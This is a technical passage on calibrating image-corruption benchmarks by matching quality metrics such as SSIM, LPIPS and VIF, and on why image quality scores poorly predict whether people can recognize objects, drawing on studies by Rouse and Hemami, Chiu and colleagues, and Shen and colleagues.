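Choosing one setting to match the average score brightens both photographs equally but leaves them with very different scores. Choosing a separate setting for each image gives them the same score, but the bright photograph is then brightened more than twice as much as the dark one and loses most of its contrast, while the dark one loses none. This happens because SSIM heavily penalizes brightness changes in dark areas. Matching the score for each image therefore builds the metric's bias into the choice of settings.

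Matching the average score suits a benchmark that imitates camera faults, because an overexposed camera makes the same error in every scene. It is almost a requirement for video. *RobustSpring* adds 0.39 to every frame so that the brightness doesn't flicker over time or differ between the left and right cameras. However, the same shift damages some images more than others. Any pixel above 0.61 turns white, so the bright photograph in the example would become blank, while the pattern in the dark one would remain intact.

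To study how scores relate to recognition in individual images, researchers need to control each image's score. They can solve for the corruption strength separately for every image, or produce many corrupted images and sample them evenly over the metric's range, as has been done with VIF.

### Matching four corruptions at an LPIPS of 0.35

The LPIPS scores that Becker and colleagues measured on COCO are enough for a rough match between native levels. Gaussian blur scores 0.316 at level 2 and 0.402 at level 3. If the score rises in a straight line between them, it reaches 0.35 at level

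$$
2+\frac{0.35-0.316}{0.402-0.316}\approx 2.4
$$

The same calculation for three other types, with PSNR interpolated in the same way, gives the following. The settings assume the standard ImageNet-C lists.

| Corruption type | Level at LPIPS 0.35 | Approximate setting | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.2 | standard deviation 0.09 | 21.6 |
| Gaussian blur | 2.4 | width 2.4 pixels | 23.7 |
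| Fog | 4.2 | between levels 4 and 5 | 12.1 |
| JPEG compression | 3.9 | quality 10 | 25.6 |

Mild noise and nearly the strongest fog therefore count as equally severe. The PSNR of the four still ranges from about 12 to 26 dB, so matching one metric does not equalize the other.

Whole levels of some corruptions come fairly close to an LPIPS score of 0.35. Noise at level 1, blur at level 2, and fog and JPEG at level 4 score between 0.316 and 0.354. Pixelation and the saturation change never reach 0.35, even at level 5, while zoom blur is already above it at level 1. The elastic transformation crosses 0.35 twice, at about level 2.5 and level 4.3, because its levels are out of order. Before matching these four types, a benchmark builder would have to extend the ranges of pixelation, saturation and zoom blur, and correct the order of the elastic transformation's levels.

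The settings found on one dataset may not transfer to another. On the high-resolution photographs that Liao and colleagues used, LPIPS reaches 0.35 at a blur width of about 1.4 pixels and a noise standard deviation of about 0.075. The blur from the COCO match is 1.7 times as wide, but the noise is only 1.2 times as strong. On the high-resolution photographs, the COCO settings would give an LPIPS of about 0.5 for the blur and about 0.42 for the noise, so the two would no longer match. Differences in image size and content could explain this, or a different network behind LPIPS could. Either way, a benchmark builder needs to repeat the search for each new dataset.

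### Matching a new benchmark to an old one

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, used matching to align a new set of corruptions with ImageNet-C's. Most of their 20 types use the depth of the scene. Motion blur moves nearby objects further than distant ones, for example, and fog gets thicker with distance. Their fog follows the standard optical model

$$
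I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta\, d(x)}
$$

where *R* is the clean image, *A* the light scattered by the air, *d* the distance to the scene at pixel *x*, and *t* the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera. A larger *β* means thicker fog.

Without calibration, the strengths of the new types didn't match the old levels. Kar and colleagues therefore adjusted each type that has a two-dimensional counterpart until its average SSIM equalled the counterpart's at every level. For fog, they had to find a *β* for each of the five levels. They gave types without a counterpart settings that grow stronger over a similar SSIM range. The starter dataset applies 14 types to 16,000 images of indoor scenes, producing about a million corrupted images. The calibration left out changes of viewpoint, occlusion and object size. These change the scene itself, so SSIM would have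 no matching pixels to compare.

This design makes level 3 of the new fog comparable with level 3 of the old fog, but it doesn't put different corruptions on a common scale, because it copies the old benchmark's unevenness between them. For instance, on the ImageNet photographs measured by Zhang and colleagues, level 1 has an SSIM of 0.73 for motion blur and 0.64 for fog. New versions matched to these scores would differ by the same amount.

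Even a corruption and its counterpart can have the same average SSIM for different reasons. If *β* is set in the new fog so that a surface 10 metres away keeps half its contrast, one at 5 metres keeps 71% and one at 20 metres keeps 25%. The old fog ignores depth, so a foreground object may be clearer in the new fog even though the two images have the same overall score.

The matching did not make the two benchmarks equally hard, and which one was harder depended on the model. A basic network had an average prediction error of 8.15 on the old corruptions and 7.08 on the new ones. A stronger network, which had also trained on the old corruptions, had errors of 5.78 and 5.94. Exactly equal errors were unlikely because the sets contain different types of corruption, but the reversal suggests that training on a corruption makes it easier for a model without changing the corruption's SSIM.

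### Two metrics at once

Zhang and colleagues used PSNR and SSIM to set the severity levels of their six sensor faults. They measured both metrics on 500 photographs per dataset, sampled across the classes. Both scores had to fall from each level to the next and stay within ranges modelled on ImageNet-C. At level 1, this meant a PSNR near 25 dB and a high SSIM, and at level 5, a PSNR of 12–14 dB and an SSIM of 0.30–0.40.

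On ImageNet, the results at level 5 fit the PSNR target much better than the SSIM target:

| Sensor fault at level 5 | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixel dropout | 12.8 | 0.30 |
| Row and column dropout | 12.3 | 0.36 |
| Structured pixel dropout | 12.2 | 0.28 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 11.4 | 0.14 |
| Sparse occlusion | 12.3 | 0.61 |
| Patch masking | 11.8 | 0.67 |

Each fault has only one setting, such as the share of pixels lost, and one setting generally can't satisfy two targets. No value puts either patch masking or salt-and-pepper noise inside both ranges. Patch masking covers 30% of the picture and leaves the rest untouched, which keeps SSIM high. Lowering its SSIM to 0.40 would require covering roughly 55% of the picture, which would reduce the PSNR to about 9 dB. Salt-and-pepper noise has the opposite problem, because its PSNR is 16.4 dB when it affects 7% of the pixels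 and reaches an SSIM of 0.35.

The ImageNet-C levels that served as a model also don't follow a single standard. JPEG at level 5 has a PSNR of 24.7 dB, which makes it far milder by that metric than any of the new faults at level 5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their level 5 is often harsher than level 5 of the ImageNet-C types, so they warn against treating equal levels as equally difficult.

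They calibrated the levels with the metrics before testing any model, so the models' weaknesses did not shape the levels. However, they describe level 5 as strong enough to clearly lower accuracy without reducing it to guessing. PSNR and SSIM cannot guarantee that, so the claim depends on the accuracy results.

### A separate SSIM target for noise

*RobustSpring* sets different SSIM targets for different types of corruption instead of adding a metric. It uses 20 corruption types to test models that estimate motion and depth from stereo video. Each type has a single strength, because one model's output on all 20 fills 2.1 terabytes. The designers tuned the settings until the average SSIM was about 0.7 for 16 types (final values 0.70 to 0.75) and about 0.2 for the four kinds of noise (0.20 to 0.22).

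The lower target is meant to make noise look as strong as the other effects. An SSIM of 0.7 would be a poor target for noise. According to the SSIM formula, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02, or 5 on the 0–255 scale, lowers the SSIM of a flat patch to 0.7. On ImageNet photographs, level 1 noise, the mildest in ImageNet-C, already lowers SSIM to 0.58, so a target of 0.7 would require even weaker noise.

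The settings found by matching the score correspond to very different severity levels in ImageNet-C. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.115, close to level 2, while the Gaussian blur is 4 pixels wide, as at level 4. The JPEG quality is 6, below the 7 used at level 5. The video frames are larger than ImageNet-C's images, so the same blur width covers a smaller part of the scene. Even so, applying level 3 of every corruption type would give a quite different balance of severity.

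*RobustSpring* justifies its two targets by citing Horé and Ziou's finding that SSIM reacts more to noise than to blur. The designers chose the value of 0.2 by their own judgement, then checked it in a user study.

### What the user study asked

The study covered five corruption types: contrast, fog, Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and pixelation. Each page showed a clean frame and three versions of it with the same corruption, at SSIM values of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, in random order. Participants picked the version that looked "reasonably" corrupted, meaning clearly degraded but still recognizably close to the original. Over 14 runs of ten pages each, their choices matched the benchmark's setting in 87% of cases, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement in individual runs ranged from 70% to 100%.

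This is good evidence that the chosen strengths are moderate, but much weaker evidence that they are equal across corruption types, because no page showed two types together. People may accept both fairly mild fog and fairly strong noise as reasonable. To test equality, the study could have had people view the clean frame beside a foggy and a noisy version and choose which had changed more, as in the human comparisons used to train LPIPS.

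The three strengths were also far apart. Someone who preferred 0.7 to both 0.95 and 0.2 might have liked 0.6 or 0.8 even better. For noise, the benchmark's setting was the strongest of the three, so participants could not say that it should be stronger.

The overall agreement doesn't show how high agreement was for noise, the type for which the special target was introduced. If the five types appeared equally often, 28 of the 140 choices concerned noise. If all 18 disagreements were about noise, agreement on noise was only 36%, close to guessing. This extreme case is unlikely, but ruling it out requires results for each type.

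### Leaving the input distance out of the score

*RobustSpring* also uses the matching to simplify its robustness score. The score starts from the size of the change in a model's prediction *f* when a corruption turns the clean image *I* into *I^c*, divided by the size of the change in the image.

$$
L^{c}=\frac{\lVert f(I)-f(I^{c})\rVert}{\lVert I-I^{c}\rVert},\qquad R^{c}=M\big[f(I),f(I^{c})\big]
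$$

The designers argue that the corrupted images all differ from the originals by a similar amount because their SSIM values are matched. They therefore drop the denominator and report *R^c*, the distance between the two predictions under a measure *M*. For motion, *M* can be the average distance in pixels between the motion vectors predicted for the clean and the corrupted video.

Matching SSIM doesn't equalize the denominator, which is a difference in pixel values. Brightening an image by adding 0.39 to every pixel changes pixel values by 0.39 on average, if few pixels hit the upper limit. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.115 has a typical pixel error of 0.115, less than a third as much. The motion model SEA-RAFT scores 0.21 pixels under brightness and 1.49 under Gaussian noise, so noise appears about 7 times as harmful. With the denominator restored, it would appear about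 24 times as harmful.

Dropping the denominator changes how much each corruption type counts in an average over types, but it doesn't affect comparisons between models on a single type, because all of them receive the same images. SEA-RAFT and its closest competitor, GMFlow, have averages of 2.96 and 2.98 pixels, so another weighting could easily reverse their order. *RobustSpring* reduces this risk by also publishing a median, a ranking based on pairwise comparisons, and the results for each type.

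Corruption types with the same SSIM still affect the models very differently. Rain and brightness both have an SSIM of 0.70, but SEA-RAFT's prediction moves by 16.73 pixels under rain, 80 times as far as under brightness. Falling drops really do move, so a change in the prediction is not always a mistake. But when the designers excluded the pixels covered by rain, about 90% of the image, the scores changed by at most 5%, so most of the effect comes from a disturbance that spreads beyond the drops.

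### How far a correction per family can go

The two SSIM targets imply that one value can't serve all corruption types. They also suggest a practical compromise in which people judge once how strong each family of corruptions should be, then use the metric to find the settings within that family. This is reasonable for Gaussian, impulse, speckle and shot noise, since all four scatter errors over the picture and lower SSIM in much the same way.

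The 16 types that share the target of 0.7 form a less natural group. They include brightness and the elastic transformation, which lower SSIM for different reasons, and the user study tested neither. A careful benchmark builder would probably need more than two targets and would have to set them using side-by-side judgements.

Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) found in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* that matching within a narrow family, in this case blur, also has limits. ImageNet-C's defocus blur spreads each point of light into an even disc. Real lens faults, such as astigmatism and coma, spread it into other shapes, often with coloured fringes. For each of the five severity levels, Müller and colleagues adjusted the strength of each lens fault in small steps until its blur matched the disc as closely as possible.

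They compared the blurs by SSIM, by PSNR and by how much contrast remains in increasingly fine patterns, a standard measure of lens quality. For part of the comparison, they used test charts in place of photographs, one with a slanted edge and one with randomly scattered discs. This takes less work than measuring a whole dataset, but it relies on charts responding to blur as photographs do.

Across 70 networks tested on ImageNet, accuracy under the lens faults still differed from accuracy under the disc blur at the same level, and the ranking of the networks changed with the shape of the blur. Imperfect matching could explain part of the difference in accuracy, but it explains the changed rankings less well, because a blur that is too strong should hurt most networks in a similar way. The shape itself seems to matter, so even carefully matched blurs from one family are not interchangeable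 as tests.

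## Why image quality does not predict whether people can recognize the object

Matching images on a quality metric can at best make them look equally changed or equally good. People may still recognize the objects in some of them more often than in others, because how good a picture looks and how easily people recognize its objects depend on partly different features.

A photocopied snapshot of a dog has lost nearly all its grey tones and looks harsh, but anyone can still recognize the dog. A smooth, slightly soft photograph of a lake may look pleasant even if the bird in the distance is a smudge nobody could identify. Most people would rate the lake photograph higher for quality, even though they could identify the animal only in the photocopy. A visible change, such as a slight increase in colour saturation, may affect neither the quality rating nor recognition.

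### The recognition threshold

David Rouse and Sheila Hemami, engineers at Cornell University, studied the usefulness of pictures by starting with unrecognizable ones and adding information step by step. The recognition threshold is the first picture in the sequence whose content an observer identifies correctly.

Rouse and Hemami (2007), in *Quantifying the use of structure in cognitive tasks*, used participants' descriptions of what they saw to find the point at which pictures built from standard mathematical components became meaningful. This happened once fine detail, which conveys shape, exceeded a seemingly fixed share of the content.

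*Analyzing the role of visual structure* (Rouse and Hemami, 2008) then tested whether full-reference metrics could predict the threshold in two kinds of sequence. Signal-based sequences add mathematical components according to models of the early stages of human vision. Structure-preserving sequences treat the objects in the scene as the basic components. The test is demanding because a common scale should give the same score at the threshold of either sequence.

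One of the metrics was MS-SSIM, the multi-resolution version of SSIM. In Rouse and Hemami's modified version, the cross-correlation component, which compares patterns, correlated better with the average thresholds for the two kinds of sequence than the standard component did. They concluded that visual structure matters for recognition.

*Influence of Sinogram Affirmed Iterative Reconstruction of CT Data* later used the modified metric in medicine, to compare scans containing an artificial lesion with otherwise identical scans without one. The more similar the two scans, the harder the lesion should be to detect. The task is to notice a difference, so a similarity score is a reasonable measure of how useful the scans are. To name a dog in fog, a person has to work out what the object is as well as notice that something is there.

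### Scoring quality and usefulness separately

Rouse, Hemami and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating the usefulness of distorted natural images*, collected two sets of human scores for the same 243 distorted pictures, one for quality and one for usefulness, which they call utility. The pictures came from nine greyscale photographs, each showing one or two main objects or a person doing something, such as skiing. There were five types of distortion:

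- JPEG compression
- JPEG2000 compression
- blocking, which replaces each block of 8 by 8 pixels with its average grey level
- texture smoothing, which flattens textures but largely spares edges
- texture smoothing with a high-pass filter, which also removes the broad areas of light and shade

For the quality scores, 25 people viewed each picture for ten seconds, without the original beside it, and rated it on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent".

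For the utility scores, 82 people saw pairs of differently distorted versions of one photograph and answered the question "Which image tells you more about the content?" Rouse and colleagues converted these choices into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each picture *i* a value *u_i* such that the probability of choosing picture *i* over picture *j* is

$$
p_{ij}=\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}}
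$$

If people choose one picture over another three times out of four, its value is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher. Rouse and colleagues then rescaled the values for each photograph:

$$
U_i=100\,\frac{u_i-u_{\mathrm{threshold}}}{u_{\mathrm{lossless}}-u_{\mathrm{threshold}}}
$$

A utility of 0 corresponds to the recognition threshold, and 100 to a compressed copy that people can't tell from the original.

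The threshold came from a second experiment, in which 46 "writers" viewed sequences of pictures from most to least distorted and typed what they could recognize. Three "readers", who could see the original photograph, then chose the first description in each sequence that showed the writer had recognized the photograph's basic content. The experiment covered JPEG2000 and the two kinds of texture smoothing. The utility values at the threshold were statistically equivalent for all three, which suggests that utility is a common scale for at least these distortions near the point of recognition.

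Bruner and Potter had found that people who first see a very degraded picture tend to hold on to wrong guesses, so starting with the most distorted picture may have delayed recognition. To allow for this, Rouse and colleagues included pictures with utilities down to −15 when they compared utility with quality. This left 163 of the 243 pictures, because the other 80 were far below the threshold.

### Where the two rankings diverge

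Quality and utility agree well over the 163 pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Much of this agreement arises because the pictures range from unrecognizable to nearly perfect. The link is weaker within narrower bands of quality, with a linear correlation of 0.82 for low-quality pictures, 0.62 for medium quality and 0.60 for high quality.

The drop in correlation is weak evidence on its own, because narrowing the range of any variable tends to lower its correlations. The spread of utility is more informative. Medium-quality pictures have utilities from 21 to 115, nearly the whole scale, and a fifth of them score above 90. Someone who matched corruptions at "fair" quality could therefore pair a picture that is barely useful with one that is as useful as the original.

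At low quality, small differences in rating correspond to large differences in utility. Rouse and colleagues suggest that people judge very poor pictures largely by whether they can make out the content. At high quality, utility has nearly levelled off, so further improvements make the picture look better but not much more informative.

Most of the medium-quality pictures with high utility had gone through the high-pass filter. Compared with texture smoothing alone, adding the filter lowered the quality rating by 0.53 points on average but left the utility of most photographs unchanged. It made the skier photograph more useful, perhaps because the halos it produced around the edges made the skier stand out. One filtered version scored significantly above 100, so people found it more informative than the original.

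The filter did lower the utility of the best versions of three photographs, which showed an airplane, a backhoe and two caged birds. Light and shade may carry some information about these scenes, but Rouse and colleagues think it more likely that people who found two versions equally informative chose the nicer one. If so, the utility scores contain some quality judgement, and the experiment understates the difference between utility and quality.

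All nine photographs had large, conspicuous subjects. Rouse and colleagues expect that people would need a higher-quality image to recognize a small object, such as a flower pot in the background. The relation between quality and recognition therefore also depends on what people are asked to recognize.

### How the metrics performed

Rouse and colleagues compared several metrics with both sets of scores and tested how well each metric separates recognizable from unrecognizable pictures. The last column of the table shows this separation as an AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

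| Metric | Rank correlation with utility | Rank correlation with quality | Separating recognizable pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.520 | 0.598 | 0.768 |
| SSIM | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.924 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.731 | 0.713 | 0.935 |
| VIF | 0.959 | 0.929 | 0.978 |
| Modified VIF | 0.928 | 0.938 | 0.973 |
| NICE, Sobel edges | 0.951 | 0.932 | 0.980 |
| NICE, Canny edges | 0.937 | 0.914 | 0.980 |

The utility column covers the 163 pictures near or above the threshold, and the quality column covers all 243, so small differences between the two columns mean little. The values in the last column are high partly because a third of the pictures chosen were far below the threshold, which makes them easy to separate from nearly intact ones.

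PSNR, SSIM and MS-SSIM predicted utility poorly, mainly because of the high-pass filter. It removed broad light and shade, which lowered the scores heavily, although people could still recognize what the picture showed. Removing SSIM's luminance term, which compares local brightness, raised its linear correlation with utility from 0.85 to 0.92. PSNR shows a similar bias on ImageNet-C, where it gives the brightness corruption very low scores even though classifiers handle it fairly easily.

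VIF avoids this problem because fine detail dominates its score. VIF adds up information across subbands, and those with fine detail contain many more coefficients than the coarse ones. Rouse and colleagues also tested a modified VIF that divides each scale's contribution by its number of coefficients. Coarse light and shade then count for more, because photographs have most of their energy there.

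This change had a clearer effect on an earlier set of pictures, made from five photographs, which Rouse and Hemami describe in *Natural Image Utility Assessment Using Image Contours*. On the 62 pictures near or above the recognition threshold, the modified VIF had a higher rank correlation with quality than the original (0.974 against 0.942) but a lower one with utility (0.886 against 0.969). Changing the weight of coarse and fine detail can therefore make VIF a better measure of quality but a worse measure of utility.

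Rouse and colleagues conclude that a metric that accurately predicts quality can't also accurately predict utility across many distortions. This is too strong if "accurately" only means a high correlation. If quality and utility have a linear correlation of *r*, a single score can correlate with both at up to

$$
\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}
$$

Across the 163 pictures, the correlation *r* between quality and utility is 0.909, so no single metric can correlate with both above 0.977. VIF comes fairly close to this limit for both. For medium-quality pictures, *r* is 0.62 and the limit falls to 0.90. A perfect quality metric would fall well short of that limit, because its correlation with utility would be only 0.62.

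### Comparing outlines instead of pixels

The last metric in the table, NICE (natural image contour evaluation), measures damage to outlines. It first detects the edges in the original and the distorted picture and records them as black-and-white maps. It then thickens the edges in both maps slightly, so that a small shift doesn't count as an error. Finally, it counts the pixels where the maps disagree and divides by the number of edge pixels in the original:

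$$
\mathrm{NICE}=\frac{\text{edge pixels lost}+\text{edge pixels added}}{\text{edge pixels in the original}}
$$

If the original map has 1,000 edge pixels and the distortion removes 200 and adds 100, the score is 0.3. A score of 0 means the edge maps are identical.

The thickening step is important. In the test on five photographs, leaving it out raised the typical error of the Sobel edge detector version from 8.1 to 11.4 utility points. It is less clear which detector is better. The more elaborate Canny detector did worse than Sobel on those five photographs. Its typical error was slightly smaller on the later set of nine, but the difference was not statistically significant.

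Rouse and colleagues also split VIF into a contour part and a texture part. The contour part alone predicted utility with a typical error of 10.7 points, compared with 18.3 for the texture part and 12.4 for the whole metric. The contour part was not significantly better than the whole metric, but the texture part was clearly worse. This supports the idea that people rely mainly on outlines to identify content.

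NICE still wouldn't provide a common scale for ImageNet-C. None of the five distortions adds random noise, and Rouse and colleagues warn that the Canny detector often finds false edges in noisy pictures. People can ignore a moderate amount of noise, so NICE would make it seem more harmful than it is.

Loss of contrast causes the opposite error. The Sobel version sets its edge threshold relative to the average edge strength in each picture. If a uniform haze halves the contrast, the threshold falls in proportion and the edge map stays the same, so NICE is 0. Apart from rounding errors and clipped pixels, NICE would also be 0 for the ImageNet-C contrast corruption at level 5, which leaves a twentieth of the original contrast and can make objects very hard to see.

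### Photographs taken by blind people

Artificial distortions leave out many of the ways real photographs become unreadable. In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) studied 39,181 photographs that blind people had taken with VizWiz, an app that sends pictures to sighted helpers for a description or an answer to a question. Five paid workers looked at each photograph and either captioned it or marked it as too poor to recognize. They also noted flaws such as blur, bad framing or a finger over the lens.

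By this test, 14.8% of the photographs were unrecognizable. A sideways picture has an obvious flaw, but a viewer can turn it, and only 8.3% of the photographs that needed rotating were unrecognizable. The share was just over 40% for photographs that were too dark, too bright or obstructed.

Chiu and colleagues then applied five no-reference metrics: BRISQUE, the similar NIQE, and three neural networks trained on rated pictures. For every metric, the scores of recognizable and unrecognizable photographs overlapped heavily, so no cut-off would separate the two groups well.

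The researchers suggest two explanations. The metrics may not work well on flaws caused by real cameras and photographers, since existing collections of rated images contain mostly artificial distortions. A picture with a low quality score can also have recognizable content. The labels may add to the overlap, because two of the five workers were enough to mark a photograph as unrecognizable, even if the other three described it.

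This result concerns quality scores in general and is not direct evidence about full-reference metrics, because these photographs have no clean originals. Corruption benchmarks also don't test many of the flaws. If the photographer cuts off most of an object, for example, the photograph can still be sharp and free of noise, and a perfect copy of it would be just as hard to caption.

### Object and background in one average

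Full-reference metrics have their own reasons for missing a loss of recognizability. PSNR and SSIM average over the whole picture, so the background can outweigh the object. Suppose a bird covers 4% of a photograph, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. One corruption replaces the bird with a flat patch, giving an MSE of 0.04 inside it and leaving the rest untouched. Another does the same amount of damage to everything except the bird. If SSIM is 0 in the damaged area and 1 elsewhere, ignoring the windows along the border, the scores are:

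| Damage | Bird visible? | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only | No | 28.0 | 0.96 |
| Background only | Yes | 14.2 | 0.04 |

The picture without a bird gets much better scores. Its PSNR is close to the average for COCO photographs compressed at ImageNet-C's mildest JPEG level.

Bowen, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) note in *Visual stream connectivity predicts assessments of image quality* that some metrics give more weight to regions likely to attract attention. This would help predict whether people can recognize a bird if the bird stands out, but the regions that attract attention may not be the ones that identify the object. For example, a bright sign in the background may draw the eye without helping anyone name the bird.

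NICE has a similar problem with outlines because it counts every detected edge equally. In the photograph of the caged birds, the strong edges of the bars survive heavy distortion. The version of NICE that uses the Canny detector therefore detects little damage and overestimates the picture's usefulness, although people presumably care more about the birds. In the skier photograph, most of the detected edges are in the snow. Even mild distortion erases them, so NICE underestimates the picture's usefulness. Without these two photographs, NICE's linear correlation with utility rises from 0.94 to 0.97, and its typical error falls from 13.3 to 9.3 points.

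### A gradual score and an abrupt change

Recognition can also change quickly over a small part of a metric's range. As a simple model, let *s* be a metric score that rises as the picture gets closer to the original. The share of people who recognize the object is

$$
P(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-t)/w}}
$$

where *t* is the score at which half of them succeed, and *w* sets how gradual the change is. Suppose *w* is 0.03, and *t* is 0.30 for one corruption type and 0.40 for another. At a score of 0.60, more than 99% of people recognize the object under either type. At 0.15, fewer than 1% do. But at 0.35, the shares are 84% and 16%.

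The metric's error is 0.10 throughout, but it matters only near the threshold. Matching at mild levels would therefore be fairly safe. The risk is greatest at the upper levels of a benchmark, where the object is barely visible.

### High correlations within one distortion

Quality scores are a much better guide to recognition when only one type of distortion is involved. In the study by Rouse and colleagues, the rank correlation between quality and utility was 0.94 for JPEG, 0.95 for JPEG2000 and 0.93 for texture smoothing, but 0.87 for the high-pass filter. PSNR, SSIM and MS-SSIM also predicted utility significantly better once they removed the high-pass pictures from the set. Compression and smoothing damage the fine detail that people need for recognition, which also lowers the quality rating.

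These correlations are high partly because of how the utility scores were constructed. People never compared two levels of the same distortion on the same photograph. Rouse and colleagues assumed that people would choose the less distorted version 99% of the time. This is plausible for the widely spaced levels they used, but it largely guarantees that utility rises as the distortion weakens. The correlations could still have been lower, because each one pools different photographs, which could have had quite different utilities at the same quality.

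A metric can predict recognizability well within one corruption type even if it fails to do so across types. PSNR is similar for machine accuracy, since it ranks the severity levels of a single type in the same order as accuracy does. A benchmark builder could test human viewers to find the score at which each corruption type reaches a chosen recognition rate, then use the metric to set milder and more severe levels around that score.

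VIF might reduce the need for separate targets, since it predicted utility well across all five distortions in the 2011 study. But those distortions didn't include noise, fog or warps, and people chose the more informative of two pictures instead of naming objects. To test VIF as a common scale, researchers would need to measure how often people name the object correctly when images with different types of corruption have the same VIF score.

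## A human test of one common scale: recognition at equal VIF

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed people pictures with 14 types of corruption, computed each picture's VIF, and recorded how often people chose the right category. Their main aim was to compare neural networks with people over the whole range from intact to unreadable pictures, but the responses also show whether pictures with equal VIF are equally recognizable.

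### Visual change

Shen and colleagues convert VIF, the estimated share of visual information that survives, into a measure of damage called visual change:

$$
\Delta_v(x,x')=\max\bigl(0,\;1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x')\bigr)
$$

Here *x* is the original picture and *x′* is the corrupted one. A picture that keeps 30% of its visual information has a Δv of 0.7. In one of the paper's example photographs, very light frost gives a Δv of 0.005, and two heavier levels of frost give 0.71 and 0.96.

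The measure comes from *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022), a paper on safety requirements for vision software in machines such as self-driving cars. Its principle is that a change that doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect the software's decisions either. Such a requirement needs a limit on the size of the change. Hu and colleagues set their limits in terms of Δv rather than the corruption setting, because the same setting can damage one photograph much more than another.

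Their version also used a second metric, VSNR (visual signal-to-noise ratio), to set Δv to 0 when a change was too faint to see. Shen and colleagues dropped this step.

### From pictures to a robustness score

The score that Shen and colleagues built on Δv is called visually-continuous corruption robustness, or VCR. It is a model's average accuracy on one corruption type when every value of Δv from 0 to 1 counts equally. If *s*(*v*) is the accuracy on pictures with a visual change of *v*, then

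$$
R=\int_0^1 s(v)\,dv
$$

The estimate takes six steps:

1. Draw a clean photograph at random, and a setting at random from the corruption's whole range.
2. Corrupt the photograph and compute its Δv.
3. Assign the picture to one of 40 equal bins of Δv, and record whether the model's answer is right.
4. After many pictures, compute the share of right answers in each bin that holds enough of them.
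5. Fit a smooth curve that never rises as Δv increases and that starts at the accuracy on clean pictures.
6. Take the area under the curve.

Random settings don't spread the pictures evenly over the bins, but this has little effect on the score. A bin with more pictures gives a more precise accuracy but doesn't count for more in the score, and the curve fills in any empty bins. Accuracy on ImageNet-C, by contrast, is an average over pictures, so the values of Δv that are common in the benchmark dominate the result.

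An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two models have the following accuracies, with straight lines between the points:

| Δv | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 6% |
| Model B | 80% | 78% | 70% | 34% | 6% |

The area under each curve is the sum of four strips, each 0.25 wide. The height of a strip is the average of the accuracies at its two ends:

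$$
R_A=0.25\,(0.75+0.65+0.50+0.23)\approx 0.53,\qquad R_B=0.25\,(0.79+0.74+0.52+0.20)\approx 0.56
$$

Model B scores higher overall across the full range. On a benchmark with only pictures spread evenly over Δv values above 0.75, model A would score higher, with 23% against 20%.

Weighting every value of Δv equally is also a choice. It would be natural if each step of Δv made recognition harder by the same amount, but the human results below show that it doesn't. Someone who cares mainly about heavy damage could reasonably give higher values more weight.

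Shen and colleagues also compute the score by counting an answer as right if it matches the model's answer for the clean picture. This version needs no labels, so it suits software already in use.

### How much of the range ImageNet-C covers

For each corruption type, Shen and colleagues sorted ImageNet-C's pictures into the Δv bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 pictures. They did the same for their own test sets, which have 50,000 pictures per type.

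| Corruption type | Covered by ImageNet-C | Covered by Shen and colleagues' test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

These percentages are all multiples of 1/39, although the paper describes 40 bins. The rounding rule in its algorithm probably explains this, because it puts a picture in the fortieth bin only if Δv is exactly 1.

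ImageNet-C lacks different parts of the Δv range for different corruption types. It has almost no pictures with Gaussian noise and a Δv below 0.5, so by VIF even its mildest noise removes about half the visual information from most photographs. Its pictures with defocus blur have a Δv between about 0.2 and 0.8. Level 1 noise therefore overlaps with the upper half of the defocus range, another sign that the native levels don't match across corruption types.

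The new test sets also have gaps at mild levels of shot and impulse noise. The amount of noise grows exponentially with the setting, so few random settings produce mild noise. The fitted curve has to interpolate between the accuracy on clean pictures and the accuracy on noisier ones in that range.

The gaps in ImageNet-C affect the ranking of models. Under Gaussian noise, two versions of NoisyMix have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C, but the newer one has a higher VCR. Another network, SIN, was trained on photographs repainted in the style of artworks, while SIN_IN_IN was trained on ordinary photographs as well. SIN has higher accuracy than SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C but a lower VCR.

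Shen and colleagues attribute both differences to the lack of mild noise in ImageNet-C. This fits how the second pair was trained, since training on ordinary photographs should help most when the damage is slight. Part of the reversal may reflect accuracy on clean pictures, where every VCR curve starts. The ImageNet-C ranking is still a fair measure of which network copes better with heavy noise.

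### The experiment with 7,718 people

The 14 corruption types came from three sources:

- nine from ImageNet-C: three noises (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four blurs (Gaussian, defocus, motion and glass), frost and brightness
- four from the image library Albumentations: plain blur, median blur, a change of hue and saturation, and colour jitter
- uniform noise, from an earlier comparison of people and networks

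Participants were recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that cut short visual processing of the image. Participants then chose one of 16 everyday categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Nobody saw the same photograph more than once, whether clean or corrupted. Shen and colleagues kept only responses from participants who passed a qualification test and checks for careless answers.

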